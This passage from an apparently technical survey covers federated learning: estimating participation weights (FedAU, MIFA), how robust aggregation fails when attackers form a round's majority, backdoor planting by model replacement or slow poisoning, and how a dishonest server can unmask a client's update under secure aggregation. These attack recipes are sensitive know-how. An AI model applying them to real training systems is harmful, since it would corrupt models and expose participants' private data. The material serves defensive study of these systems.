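In practice, the server rarely knows the participation rates. Wang and Ji's method, FedAU, estimates the weights during training. Each client counts the rounds from one appearance to the next, and the average of these intervals estimates $1/p_k$. A client that takes part in rounds 5, 8 and 20 has intervals of 5, 3 and 12, so its weight is about 6.7.

Early in training, one unusually long interval can produce a very large weight. FedAU therefore caps intervals at $K$ rounds ($K$ is not the number of clients here). When a client has been absent for $K$ rounds, it records an interval of $K$ and starts counting again. With $K = 10$, the client above records intervals of 5, 3, 10 and 2, and its weight falls to 5.

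The cutoff makes the weights steadier but too small for rare clients. For independent participation, the average recorded interval works out at

$$\frac{1 - (1-p_k)^K}{p_k}$$

With $K = 50$, a client with a participation rate of 10% gets almost its full weight of 10, but a client with a rate of 1% gets a weight of 39.5 instead of 100. Wang and Ji proved that FedAU reaches the intended objective if $K$ grows slowly with the length of training. The proof requires participation to be independent across clients and rounds.

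They tested it against several alternatives on 250 simulated clients with very different data and rates of at least 2%. The numbers below are test accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. MIFA, in the last row, reuses old updates.

| Method | Independent participation | Markov chain | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging over participants | 74.1% | 74.2% | 73.3% |
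| Inverse weighting with known rates | 77.0% | 76.9% | 76.1% |
| FedAU, $K = 50$ | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.6% |
| MIFA | 77.5% | 77.2% | 70.6% |

The gain over plain averaging is about three percentage points here. With independent participation, it was about two points on images of house numbers and six on CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs. FedAU also performed well under the two patterns that its proof does not cover.

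Estimated rates did slightly better than the true ones. Wang and Ji explain that a client with a true rate of 2% will take part about 200 times in 10,000 rounds, but 172 or 228 times would not be unusual. FedAU corrects for how often the client actually took part. The cutoff also helped. With $K$ at 500 or more, accuracy fell considerably when some clients took part very rarely.

All this depends on clients returning. Wang and Ji note that if each client takes part only once, no algorithm can reach the intended objective without extra information. They suggest letting similar devices in the same region share one estimate. The phones that trained Google's Japanese language model came close to taking part only once each.

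### Reusing old updates

*Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes MIFA, an algorithm that does not need to estimate participation rates. The server stores the latest update from every client. In each round it replaces the stored updates of the clients that took part, then averages all the stored updates, including those of absent clients. Each client therefore counts once in every round, however rarely it participates.

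For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, like those in the two-group example), MIFA converges even if an adversary chooses which clients are available, provided that every client responds in the first round and no absence lasts longer than a fixed number of rounds plus a small fraction of the rounds so far. For other losses, including those of neural networks, the proof requires a fixed limit on how long each client can be absent. Xiang and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that even uniform random selection breaks this condition, because a client can go unselected for arbitrarily many rounds in a row.

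MIFA's main advantage is speed compared with a server that selects clients at random and waits for all of them. When participation is independent, the number of rounds MIFA needs depends on the average of $1/p_k$, while the number the waiting server needs depends on the largest $1/p_k$. Suppose one client in a thousand has a participation rate of 0.1% and the rest are as in the two-group example. The average of $1/p_k$ is then about 7, but the largest value is 1,000.

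Gu and colleagues tested MIFA on 100 simulated devices, where devices holding certain image classes took part less often. MIFA did about as well as weighting updates by the inverse of known participation rates, and much better than waiting for unavailable devices. Plain averaging improved quickly at first but levelled off at a worse result on the harder task.

One drawback is storage. For a model with 10 million parameters of four bytes each, the server needs 400 gigabytes to store the last updates of 10,000 clients. Each client can instead store its own last update and send only the difference between that and its new one, but this moves the storage burden to the clients.

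Old updates also go stale, which probably explains MIFA's poor result with cyclic participation in the table. In the two-group example, suppose group B leaves for good when the model is at 0.2. Its stored updates keep pulling the model upwards with the strength they had at 0.2, even after the model has passed 0.5. Group A's downward pull grows as the model rises, but it balances group B's only at 0.8. Such a departure violates the limit on absences, so it does not contradict the proof, but a server cannot rule it out.

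### Equalising what clients get out of training

While the methods above equalise clients' contributions, Behfar and Mortier proposed in February 2026 to equalise how much clients benefit, a goal they call cumulative utility parity. A client's utility in a round is how much the model improves on that client's data. The server adds up each client's utility over the whole of training, divides the total by the client's availability $\pi_k$, and tries to make the result similar for all clients.

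The method estimates each client's availability from past rounds. It gives priority to currently available clients that have low estimated availability or have missed many rounds. It also assigns absent clients an estimated benefit based on their last known model, which shrinks the longer they are absent.

The test used 100 clients with two classes of CIFAR-10 images each and availability patterns from the 2020 phone trace. After 50 rounds, the spread of benefits relative to their average was 0.19 for the method, compared with 0.42 for PHP-FL, which adjusts for estimated participation rates, and 0.64 for q-FFL, which favours clients with high losses. Average accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for PHP-FL and 60% for q-FFL.

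The fairer figure to compare is probably 0.28, the spread without the credit for absent clients. The credit affects only the accounts, not the model, and accuracy was the same with and without it. A spread of 0.28 is still a clear improvement on the other two.

The theory is weaker than the experiment. Behfar and Mortier prove that benefits even out only if all clients gain equally, on average, from each round they join. In another result, every client is selected equally often in the long run, which is impossible for a client that is available less often than the target selection rate. For example, a phone available 1% of the time cannot take part in 10% of rounds.

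### Corrections without weights or stored updates

In Xiang and colleagues' 2023 method, the server averages the models from the clients that took part in a round and sends the result only to those clients at the end of the round. All other clients keep training their own copies. Replacing the participants' copies with their average doesn't change the mean over all clients, so the mean moves only through local training, which every client does in equal amounts. The method suits clients that keep computing when their connection fails, but not phones that are in use or off the charger.

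Their 2026 method, FedSWE, drops this requirement by compensating for missed computation when a client returns. It also allows a client's probability of being available to be zero in some rounds, as long as its average over some fixed number of rounds stays above a minimum. The proof still requires clients to come and go independently.

Rahimi and Kalogerias do not change the server's averaging, but have each client concentrate on the examples that the model handles worst. The model tends to handle data from rare clients badly, so this data gains influence without any record of who took part. The method hedges against the bias but does not restore the intended objective. It can also slow training. If clients train only on the worst 10% of their losses, the guaranteed error is up to ten times as large.

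### What inverse weighting costs in security

Inverse weighting changes what an attacker gains by joining or skipping a round. The analysis below is reasoned from the formulas, not drawn from experiments. Behfar and Mortier explicitly exclude adversarial participation from their guarantees.

The correction does help against an attacker whose clients are always online. In the earlier example, the attacker's 5 permanently online clients were 5% of those enrolled but 25% of the 20 available. If the honest clients all have the same availability rate, inverse weighting gives each of them about 6.3 times the weight of an attacker's client, which reduces the attacker's share of the total weight to 5%.

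The attacker can respond by appearing rarely. An identity that the server sees in 1% of rounds has a weight of 100, while one that it sees in 40% of rounds has a weight of 2.5, so the rare identity counts 40 times as much when it appears. Over many rounds the two have equal influence, but the rare identity's influence is concentrated in a few rounds, which the attacker can partly choose. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor shortly before training ends may need only one such round.

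In a round with nine honest participants that each have a participation rate of 40% and one Byzantine participant with a rate of 1%, the attacker makes up 10% of the participants but has 82% of the weight. A weighted median would return exactly what the attacker sent. An unweighted median would resist the attack, but it would also bring back the bias against clients that rarely participate.

A cap on the weights reduces the attacker's share but brings back some of the bias. The table shows both effects. Its last column uses the two-group example with participation rates of 40% and 1%, where the fair value is 0.5.

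| Weights | Weight of a 1% client relative to a 40% client | Attacker's share of the round by weight | Where the honest model settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Inverse, capped at 10 | 4 | 31% | 0.09 |
| FedAU with $K = 50$ | 16 | 64% | 0.28 |
| Full inverse | 40 | 82% | 0.50 |

In FedAU, each client also calculates its own weight and can multiply its update by it before sending. This makes the method compatible with secure aggregation, but the server then cannot check the weight. This hardly matters under plain averaging, because a Byzantine client can send an update of any size anyway. It matters more if the server limits the size of updates as a defence, because the limit must be high enough to accept the very large updates that honest clients that rarely participate now have good reason to send. An attacker can then send updates just as large.

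MIFA has no large weights, but if an attacker takes part once and then disappears, the server still includes the bad update in the average in every later round. It also includes cached updates from absent honest clients, which is why some defences rely on them.

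## What attackers can do when they are most of a round

When attackers supply most of a round's updates, robust aggregation rules return what the attackers want, often more exactly than plain averaging would. The attackers can also use such a round to plant a backdoor or to learn what an honest participant sent.

### Five updates for one parameter

For example, in a round with five participants and a single parameter, honest clients send values near 1 and attackers send −10. With two attackers, the updates are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With three, they are −10, −10, −10, 0.9 and 1.1.

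| Rule | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.4 | −5.6 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | −2.7 | −6.4 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two values at each end | 0.9 | −10 |
| Median | 0.9 | −10 |
| Krum | 1.0 | −10 |

To withstand two attackers, the trimmed mean has to drop two values at each end, which leaves only the median. With three attackers, the median is further from the honest values than the mean is. The median also gives the attackers more precise control, because they can set it to a chosen number just by agreeing on that number and sending it, whereas they would have to know the honest updates to do the same with the mean.

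With five updates, the proof by Blanchard and colleagues allows for one bad update, and Krum then scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. If there are two attackers, each has the other at distance 0, but its next nearest neighbour is the honest 0.9, so it scores about 119. The honest 1.0 scores 0.02 and wins. If there are three attackers, each has two neighbours at distance 0 and scores 0, the lowest possible, so an attacker wins. The altered Krum in *Fixing by Mixing*, whose proof covers two bad updates in five, gives the same results here. If the server instead uses $f = 2$ in the original formula, Krum compares each update with only one neighbour, and two identical attackers are enough to win.

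Attackers can do harm without a majority. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The median still falls within the range of the honest values, but this is no longer guaranteed once attackers are the majority.

### Why the server cannot tell which side is honest

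Suppose the server receives −10 three times and values near 1 twice. Three attackers may have sent −10, or three honest clients may have sent it because of their data while two attackers sent the values near 1. Any rule that uses only these numbers returns the same answer in both cases. If the server knew that attackers were a minority, it could choose −10. Without that knowledge, its answer will be far from the honest values in at least one case.

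*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) gives a short proof of this for users split evenly between −1 and +1. A rule that always came within 0.5 of the honest value would have to return a number within 0.5 of both −1 and +1. No such number exists, so no rule can guarantee that accuracy, however much computing power it uses.

The limit can be lower than one half when honest clients have different data. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) measures this difference by a number $B$, which describes how quickly the honest clients' gradients spread apart as their average gradient grows. It proves that the breakdown point is $1/(2+B^2)$. At $B = 1$ this is one third, so a fixed group of five clients can include at most one attacker.

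Their proof also compares two cases. In both, the updates from one group of $f$ clients move the model toward one point, and those from another group of $f$ move it toward a second point. The cases differ in which group is the attackers. The remaining $n - 2f$ clients are honest in both cases, but their losses are so flat that their updates barely move the model. The honest clients are a majority, but most of them give the server almost no evidence about which group to believe.

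The server needs information from outside the round to choose between the candidate models. It can compare the round with earlier ones to detect that −10 is a sudden change. It can test both models on data it trusts. Or it can verify identities to determine how many of the participants one person could control.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a method for cases where half or more of the data is fake. It returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. In the five-update example, the list would be 1 and −10. If only a tenth of the data is real, attackers can imitate nine other plausible data sets, so the list may need ten entries. A little trusted data may be enough to choose from the list, because the number of trusted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. However, the chosen answer can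 be no more accurate than the best one on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists. These methods are also meant for large data sets, whereas a thin round has only a few updates.

### Broken guarantees and ruined models

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, warn that a Byzantine majority can destroy the whole training run in one round. This is a worst case, and the damage depends on how large an update the server accepts, what the attackers send, and how many honest rounds follow.

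The simplest size limit is clipping, where the server shortens any update longer than $\lambda$ to length $\lambda$. The average of clipped updates cannot move the model further than $\lambda$ in one round, even if every participant is an attacker.

Suppose a one-parameter model is at its best value, and each honest round closes 10% of any gap from that value. With a limit of 1 on update size, attackers who control a round can move the model by 1, and 22 honest rounds bring it back to within 0.1. Without a limit, they could move it by a million, and recovery would take about 150 rounds. A neural network might never recover, because gradients that far out may not point back toward a good model. The server can still restore a saved copy of the model if it detects the damage.

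A backdoor is harder to notice than a large loss of accuracy, and honest training works directly against the accuracy loss but not against the backdoor. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), the model's ordinary accuracy fell when the attackers planted a backdoor and recovered over the following rounds, but the backdoor remained.

### Planting a backdoor in one round or over many

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model replacement, which can plant a backdoor in a single round. The attacker trains the current model $w_t$ on a mixture of normal and backdoored examples to get a model $w^*$ that behaves normally except on the chosen inputs. If $m$ participants have equal weight, the attacker sends $m(w^* - w_t)$. Averaging divides this by $m$, and when training is nearly finished the honest updates are small, so the new model is close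 to $w^*$. In the paper's experiments, one attacker in one round was enough for the backdoor to work every time.

Attackers can replace the model more easily when they are a majority. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that attackers in the same round split the enlarged update evenly. In a round of ten, a lone attacker has to send ten times the difference between $w^*$ and $w_t$, while six attackers each have to send 1.7 times the difference. If the server clips updates to length 1, a lone attacker can replace the current model with one at most 0.1 away, and six attackers can replace it with one up to 0.6 away. If the server uses the median, the six can each send $w^* - w_t$ without enlarging it, and the new model is exactly $w^*$.

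Attackers can instead poison the model slowly. The attack in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) keeps each malicious update close to what an honest client might send. It pulls the attacker's copy back whenever the copy strays too far from the shared model during training, and it applies another limit before sending the update. The attack starts late, when honest updates have become too small to overwrite the backdoor quickly. The backdoors reached over 90% accuracy. Even an attacker with 0.1% of the clients could succeed, given enough rounds.

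Researchers disagree about whether one-round replacement or slow poisoning is the more realistic attack. *Beyond Traditional Threats* favors the one-round attack because slow poisoning depends on the server selecting the attackers repeatedly. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacement as highly effective but less realistic. An attacker who only occasionally gets a majority has good reason to choose replacement, since most of the effect has to come from one round.

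*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested both attacks under the same conditions, with attackers controlling 10% of all clients. The table shows how often a fixed trigger, a small patch in the image, produced the attackers' answer. The photographs are from CIFAR-10, with ten clients per round, and the handwriting is from FEMNIST, a set of characters grouped by writer, with 30 clients per round.

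| Rule | One round, photographs | One round, handwriting | Many rounds, photographs | Many rounds, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 87.6% | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 0.5% | 48.9% | 66.9% |
| Median | 49.8% | 0.7% | 59.5% | 26.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 0.5% | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Clipping stopped the one-round attack, which needs very large updates, but did little against slow poisoning. Krum worked well against slow poisoning but failed against the one-round attack on photographs. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, as in the five-update example. Krum's good results also depended on the trigger. When the attackers used IBA, a stronger method that optimises the trigger against the current model, the attack succeeded every time under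 Krum on both data sets.

### How long hidden triggers last

Honest clients rarely have examples that contain the trigger, so their training does not directly correct the backdoor after the attackers leave. The backdoor fades only as far as ordinary updates happen to overwrite the parameters it depends on.

Dao and colleagues ran the attack for 300 rounds, followed it with 300 honest rounds, and measured how long the trigger still worked at least half of the time. Under plain averaging, the fixed trigger lasted 263 rounds on photographs and 48 on handwriting. Under the median, it lasted 6 rounds on photographs and 0 on handwriting. Triggers from IBA lasted 299 of the 300 rounds under nearly every aggregation rule.

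The IBA result partly reflects the trigger's ability to fool a model that has no backdoor, rather than the backdoor's persistence. Dao and colleagues observed that such optimised triggers fooled the photograph model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything, so a trigger can pass the 50% threshold without any backdoor.

The strongest claims about how long a backdoor lasts come from papers that introduce new attacks. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked over a period of 100 rounds, and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds afterwards. The attack makes the model represent triggered inputs similarly to the target class, so honest training on that class does not work against the backdoor. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds and the trigger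 kept working, even though the server used FLAME, a defence that filters out suspicious updates. Backdoors from older attacks faded gradually in the same test.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found a less durable effect. Four clients, all taking part in every round, trained a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. The client with the most data taught the model to treat incidents in dark footage as normal. It changed only the parameters that training altered least, where later updates were less likely to overwrite its changes.

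Under plain averaging, a client that attacked in every round of the attack phase made the model miss 77% of dark incidents at the peak, but ordinary accuracy fell by 7.5%. When the client attacked only occasionally, the miss rate peaked at 57% and accuracy fell by less than 2%. In every configuration, the miss rate settled below 40% within about 25 rounds after the attack ended. It took about 80 to 140 rounds on average to settle below 25%, and in some runs it stayed near 20% for hundreds of rounds.

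The occasional attack outlasted the continuous one only under plain averaging, although Kaur and colleagues stress its persistence. With FedProx, a variant that keeps local models closer to the shared one, the continuous attack lasted slightly longer. Part of the remaining 20% may be ordinary error, since an unattacked model would also miss some incidents in the dark.

The server's settings also affect how long a backdoor lasts. Dao and colleagues found that when the server applied only a tenth of each average update, the backdoor took longer to form but longer to fade. They recommend applying 40% to 60%.

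In most of these experiments, attackers were a minority of each round. The results are evidence about how long a backdoor lasts once it is in the model, but a majority helps attackers insert the backdoor in the first place, especially when the server combines updates using a median or Krum.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

The updates −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 could also come from five honest clients. The two at −10 might write in a dialect that the other three never use. The correct result would then be the mean, −3.4, but the median, 0.9, almost completely ignores these two clients. The server cannot distinguish this round from the one with two attackers.

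Participation bias makes the problem worse, because it can turn a large group into a small minority of each round. In the earlier example, groups A and B each contain half of the enrolled clients, but group A makes up four-fifths of a typical round. The best parameter value is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Plain averaging settles at 0.2. In large rounds the median is always an update from group A, so using the median moves the parameter to 0 and raises group B's loss from 0.32 to 0.5.

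The bias also makes group B look more suspicious. Both groups send updates of the same length when the model is at 0.5, but by the time it is at 0, group A's updates have shrunk to nothing and group B's have doubled. A filter that removes unusually large updates would then remove group B's.

Experiments confirm that defences discard many honest updates, but do not show that the defences single out rare groups. When Dao and colleagues trained the handwriting model from scratch with no attackers, accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 73.3% with clipping, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median.

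They also measured how often detection methods flagged honest updates in rounds without attackers. FLAME flagged 39% of them, and DeepSight, a similar method, flagged 26%. MultiKrum flagged none, but only because the experimenters gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not know. Despite its false alarms, FLAME reached 72.6% accuracy. That average is close to normal, but accuracy could still have fallen sharply for a small group of writers.

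### What a dominated round reveals

*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of secure aggregation in which each pair of participants agrees on a random mask. One participant adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. A masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds all the updates together.

With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compute their median. For example, the updates 0, 0 and 3 have the same sum as 1, 1 and 1, but their medians are 0 and 1. Without further cryptography, the server also cannot check the length of an individual update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this helps attackers, because the server cannot spot an unusual update or trace it to its sender.

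The sum protects a participant only as long as the other updates stay secret. Suppose four of five participants are attackers and their updates add up to −40. If the total is −38.9, the fifth client sent 1.1. The attackers may not need the server's help, because the difference between the old model and the new one is the average update. They can multiply it by five to get the total if they know the number of participants and how the server weights them. They can also send normal updates, so the attack leaves no trace in the model. If two honest clients remain, the attackers learn only the sum of their two updates.

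Jiang and colleagues cite attacks that recover high-quality copies of training images from a single update, even after 15,000 steps of local training.

A dishonest server can arrange such a round. If 1% of 100,000 clients collude with it, it has 1,000 colluders to choose from, while a round typically has a few hundred participants, so it can invite one honest client and fill the remaining places with colluders.

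The server often needs far fewer colluders if it abuses how secure aggregation handles dropouts. When a client drops out, its shared masks no longer cancel, so the others must help the server remove them. Each client splits the key to its shared masks into pieces and gives one to every other participant, and any $t$ pieces restore the key. Each client also adds a private mask, which it splits in the same way. If a client leaves, the others release their pieces of its key, and if it stays, they release their pieces of its private mask. The server must never get $t$ pieces of both, because it could then read the client's update.

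A dishonest server tells some honest participants that the client has left and others that it has stayed. If $x$ of the $s$ participants collude and hand over both kinds of piece, the server needs only $t - x$ of the $s - x$ honest participants for each kind. The attack therefore works if $2(t-x) \le s - x$, or $x \ge 2t - s$. With 100 participants and $t = 70$, 40 colluders are enough. A higher $t$ is safer, but the round fails if fewer than $t$ clients remain to the end.

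Colluders can also weaken differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. If each participant is supposed to add a share of the noise, colluders can leave theirs out. Jiang and colleagues calculated that with 40% dishonest participants, the measure of privacy loss would reach 11.8 after 50 rounds, when the planned limit was 6.

### How Lotto limits the server's choice

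Lotto takes client selection away from the server. Each client uses its secret key and the round number to compute a random number and a proof that it computed the number correctly. The client may take part only if its number is below a public threshold. Neither the client nor the server can choose the number, and the other participants check the proof. All participants then sign the list of those selected and compare signatures, so the server cannot show them different lists.

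The server still has some influence over which clients are selected. Lotto lets in about 30% more candidates than the round needs, and the server is supposed to remove the surplus at random. If it removes only honest clients, it can raise the expected share of colluders by a factor of about 1.3. It could also claim that few clients are enrolled, which would raise the threshold and let in more colluders, so clients refuse to take part if the announced number is too low.

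Jiang and colleagues give an example with 200,000 clients, of whom 1,000 collude, and 200 participants per round. A server that can choose participants freely can always select enough colluding clients to make up more than 5% of the round. With the Lotto protocol, the probability of this is about one in eight million. In their tests, Lotto lengthened rounds by at most 10%.

Some systems prefer clients with fast phones or useful data. For these systems, Lotto lets the server exclude the least suitable clients before holding the lottery among the rest. A dishonest server could exclude only honest clients. If 5% of all clients collude and the server excludes 75%, colluders can make up 20% of those left.

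Lotto also relies on a registry of public keys that makes it difficult to register many identities. Its lottery ties the share of colluders in a round to their share of the clients eligible at that moment. If attackers are 5% of enrolled clients but 25% of eligible ones, a fair lottery gives them about 25% of the places on average.

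## How often random selection produces an attacker majority

If attackers control 20% of enrolled clients and each round has ten participants, random selection gives them a majority in about one round in 157. Over 500 rounds, at least one such round is almost certain. If attackers control 2% of clients, as in the running example, they get a majority about once in 80 million rounds.

These figures apply when attackers and honest clients are equally available, so that attackers can get a majority only by luck. Attackers who choose when to be online can get a majority more often.

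### The chance in a single round

Suppose $N$ clients have enrolled, an attacker controls $M$ of them, and each round has $m$ participants. If all clients are equally likely to be available and the server selects uniformly among those that are, every set of $m$ clients is equally likely to make up the round. The risk of an attacker majority then doesn't depend on how many clients are available. It is the same for ten participants drawn from 50 available clients as for ten drawn from 5,000. Low availability raises this risk only if it makes the round smaller.

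There are $\binom{N}{m}$ possible sets of participants, and $\binom{M}{j}\binom{N-M}{m-j}$ of them contain exactly $j$ attackers. The number of attackers in a round, $X$, therefore follows what statisticians call a hypergeometric distribution, as *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* already noted in 2019. The chance of an attacker majority is

$$P = \sum_{j > m/2} \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{N-M}{m-j}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

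When $N$ is much larger than $m$, selecting one client barely changes the attacker's share of those left. Each participant is then an attacker with probability $q = M/N$, almost independently of the others, and the binomial distribution gives a good approximation:

$$P \approx \sum_{j > m/2} \binom{m}{j} q^j (1-q)^{m-j}$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $m = 10$, the probability of exactly six attackers is $210 \times 0.2^6 \times 0.8^4 = 0.0055$. Seven or more add 0.0009, so the probability of an attacker majority is 0.64%.

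For the running example, the approximation gives a risk of one round in 80 million and the exact formula one in 86 million. The exact risk is slightly lower because the attacker has only 200 clients, and each one selected leaves fewer for the remaining places. *Giskard* (2026), which assigns work to randomly chosen committees, uses Hoeffding's result that the standard upper bounds on the binomial risk also hold for the exact one. Its proof requires the attacker to choose which parties to corrupt before the random draw, because an attacker who could take over clients after selection could obtain a majority regardless of the draw.

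The table shows the risk for ten participants. It includes the lower counts at which Krum and the median lose their guarantees.

| Attackers among enrolled clients | Rounds with 4 or more (Krum) | Rounds with 5 or more (median) | Rounds with 6 or more (majority) | At least one majority in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003% | 0.00007% | 0.000001% | 0.0006% |
| 5% | 0.10% | 0.006% | 0.0003% | 0.14% |
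| 10% | 1.3% | 0.16% | 0.015% | 7% |
| 20% | 12% | 3.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| 30% | 35% | 15% | 4.7% | over 99.9% |

Doubling the attacker's share from 10% to 20% makes an attacker majority over 40 times as likely. At 20%, attackers rarely have a majority, but the proof for Krum in its original form does not apply to about one round in eight.

The size of the round matters just as much. The attacker's share of a round has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. At $q = 0.2$, this is 13 percentage points for ten participants and 4 for a hundred. Small rounds are risky even when attackers are rare. With 2% attackers and only three participants, attackers have a majority in 0.12% of rounds, so the chance of at least one such round in 500 is about 45%. Google's Japanese language model was trained with 6,500 devices per round. At that size, an attacker with 40% of the devices would have less than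 a one in $10^{50}$ chance of getting a majority in any given round by luck.

### The chance over a whole training run

If rounds are independent, the chance of at least one attacker majority in $T$ rounds is

$$1 - (1-P)^T$$

With $P = 0.64\%$ and $T = 500$, the chance of at least one round with an attacker majority is 96%, and the expected number of such rounds is $TP$, or about three. In the running example, even a run of 10,000 rounds has about a one in 8,000 chance of any attacker majority.

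Real rounds are not independent, because clients available in one round tend to be available in the next. In the extreme case, the same ten clients take part in all 500 rounds. With 20% attackers, the chance of any attacker majority is then 0.64%, but such a majority would last for the whole run, so the expected number of attacker-majority rounds is still about three. The formula can therefore overstate the chance that a run contains a bad round, and it does not show that bad rounds may come in long streaks. Streaks are probably worse for the server than scattered bad rounds, because there are no honest rounds in between to undo the damage.

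### How large a round has to be

A server that knows the attacker's share of enrolled clients can calculate how many participants it needs to keep the risk of an attacker majority at a level it accepts. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) gives a theorem for this calculation for robust aggregation with randomly selected clients.

They start from a standard bound on unlucky draws. The chance that attackers make up at least a share $a$ of a round, where $a$ is greater than $q$, is at most $e^{-m D(a,q)}$, with

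$$D(a,q) = a \ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $a$ is from $q$. Over $T$ rounds, the chance that it happens at least once is at most $T$ times the chance in a single round, whether or not the rounds are independent. To keep the total risk below $\delta$, the server needs $m \ge \ln(T/\delta) / D(a,q)$.

A robust rule can tolerate anything below half, so the server can choose $a$ just under $1/2$. After an allowance for whole numbers of clients, the required size is

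$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\delta)}{D(1/2,\,q)} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D(1/2,\,q) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}$$

For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the numerator is 12.2. With 20% attackers the denominator is 0.223, so the formula gives 55 + 2 = 57 participants.

The formula is conservative because it uses upper bounds. The last column below gives the smallest round size that meets the same target when the binomial probabilities are summed directly, assuming many enrolled clients and independent rounds.

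| Attackers among enrolled clients | Participants by the formula | Smallest sufficient size |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 7 |
| 10% | 26 | 17 |
| 20% | 57 | 39 |
| 30% | 143 | 97 |
| 40% | 601 | about 410 |

Training for ten times as many rounds raises the formula's requirement only from 57 to 68 when 20% of clients are attackers. A larger share of attackers raises it far more, because $D(1/2,q)$ shrinks towards zero as $q$ approaches one half.

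Allouah and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of participants per round. Below it, if enough clients are enrolled, no setting of the rule can keep the risk under $\delta$. The bound grows with the logarithm of $T/\delta$, as the formula does, so for a fixed share of attackers the two differ only by a constant factor. That factor is large in practice. At 20% attackers, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the lower bound rules out only rounds of three or fewer participants. The direct calculation is more useful here because it shows that a server needs 39.

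Meeting the minimum keeps attackers below half, but part of the training error never shrinks. That part is proportional to the share of bad updates the rule has to tolerate. In small rounds, this share has to be much larger than the attackers' share of enrolled clients. In one experiment, attackers controlled 15 of 150 clients and each round had 26 participants. A round contained 2.6 attackers on average, but the server had to set its rule to tolerate 11 attackers, or 42% of the round, to be safe for 500 rounds.

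With more participants in each round, the server needs to tolerate a smaller share of attackers, but the improvement levels off once that share is within a small multiple of the true one. The paper's formula puts this point at 186 participants per round when 20% of clients are attackers and 369 when 10% are, again for 500 rounds. More local training also helps, because it averages out some of the random noise in each honest update and leaves attackers less noise to hide in. When the team raised the number of local steps from 5 to 35, accuracy improved against the stronger attacks.

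### The test with 150 clients

To find where training fails in practice, Allouah and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine. They tested round sizes from 1 to 56 clients in steps of five, training for 500 rounds at each size. The server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then combined the results using a trimmed mean. Training failed with fewer than 30 participants per round, and the largest size tested below 30 was 26.

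The experiment assumed part of this result. Whenever a round contained more attackers than the rule could tolerate, the team assumed that the attackers took control and set every model parameter to zero. A network of this kind can't recover, because nearly all of its gradients are then zero too. The test therefore measured whether at least one such round occurred in 500 draws, and it gives little evidence of how much harm a real attacker would do in one.

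An exact calculation for this set-up gives a 61% chance of at least one such round with 21 participants, 6% with 26, and 2% with 31. The failure at 21 was therefore to be expected, but the failure at 26 was either bad luck or had some other cause. The paper presents the experiment as confirming its lower bound, but that bound is far too weak to predict a threshold near 30.

### When few clients turn up

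In Allouah and colleagues' theorem, the server chooses how many clients take part in each round, but in an open system it may have to accept whichever clients are available. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) studies this case with a focus on satellite networks, where connections are intermittent. In its setup, 30 of the 200 clients (15%) are attackers, and each client takes part in each round independently with the same probability.

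The chance of a bad round is then the hypergeometric probability averaged over all possible round sizes. When 2% of clients are available, a round has four participants on average, and attackers reach the paper's threshold of 0.33 in 21% of rounds. One attacker among three participants is enough to reach it, and rounds with exactly this make-up account for 6.6 of the 21 percentage points.

The threshold matters a great deal in rounds this small. The table below shows the results of the paper's formula for other thresholds, excluding rounds with no participants.

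| Attackers' share of the round | 2% of clients available | 3% available | 3% available, only rounds of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.33 | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| At least half | 9.6% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| More than half | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.25% |

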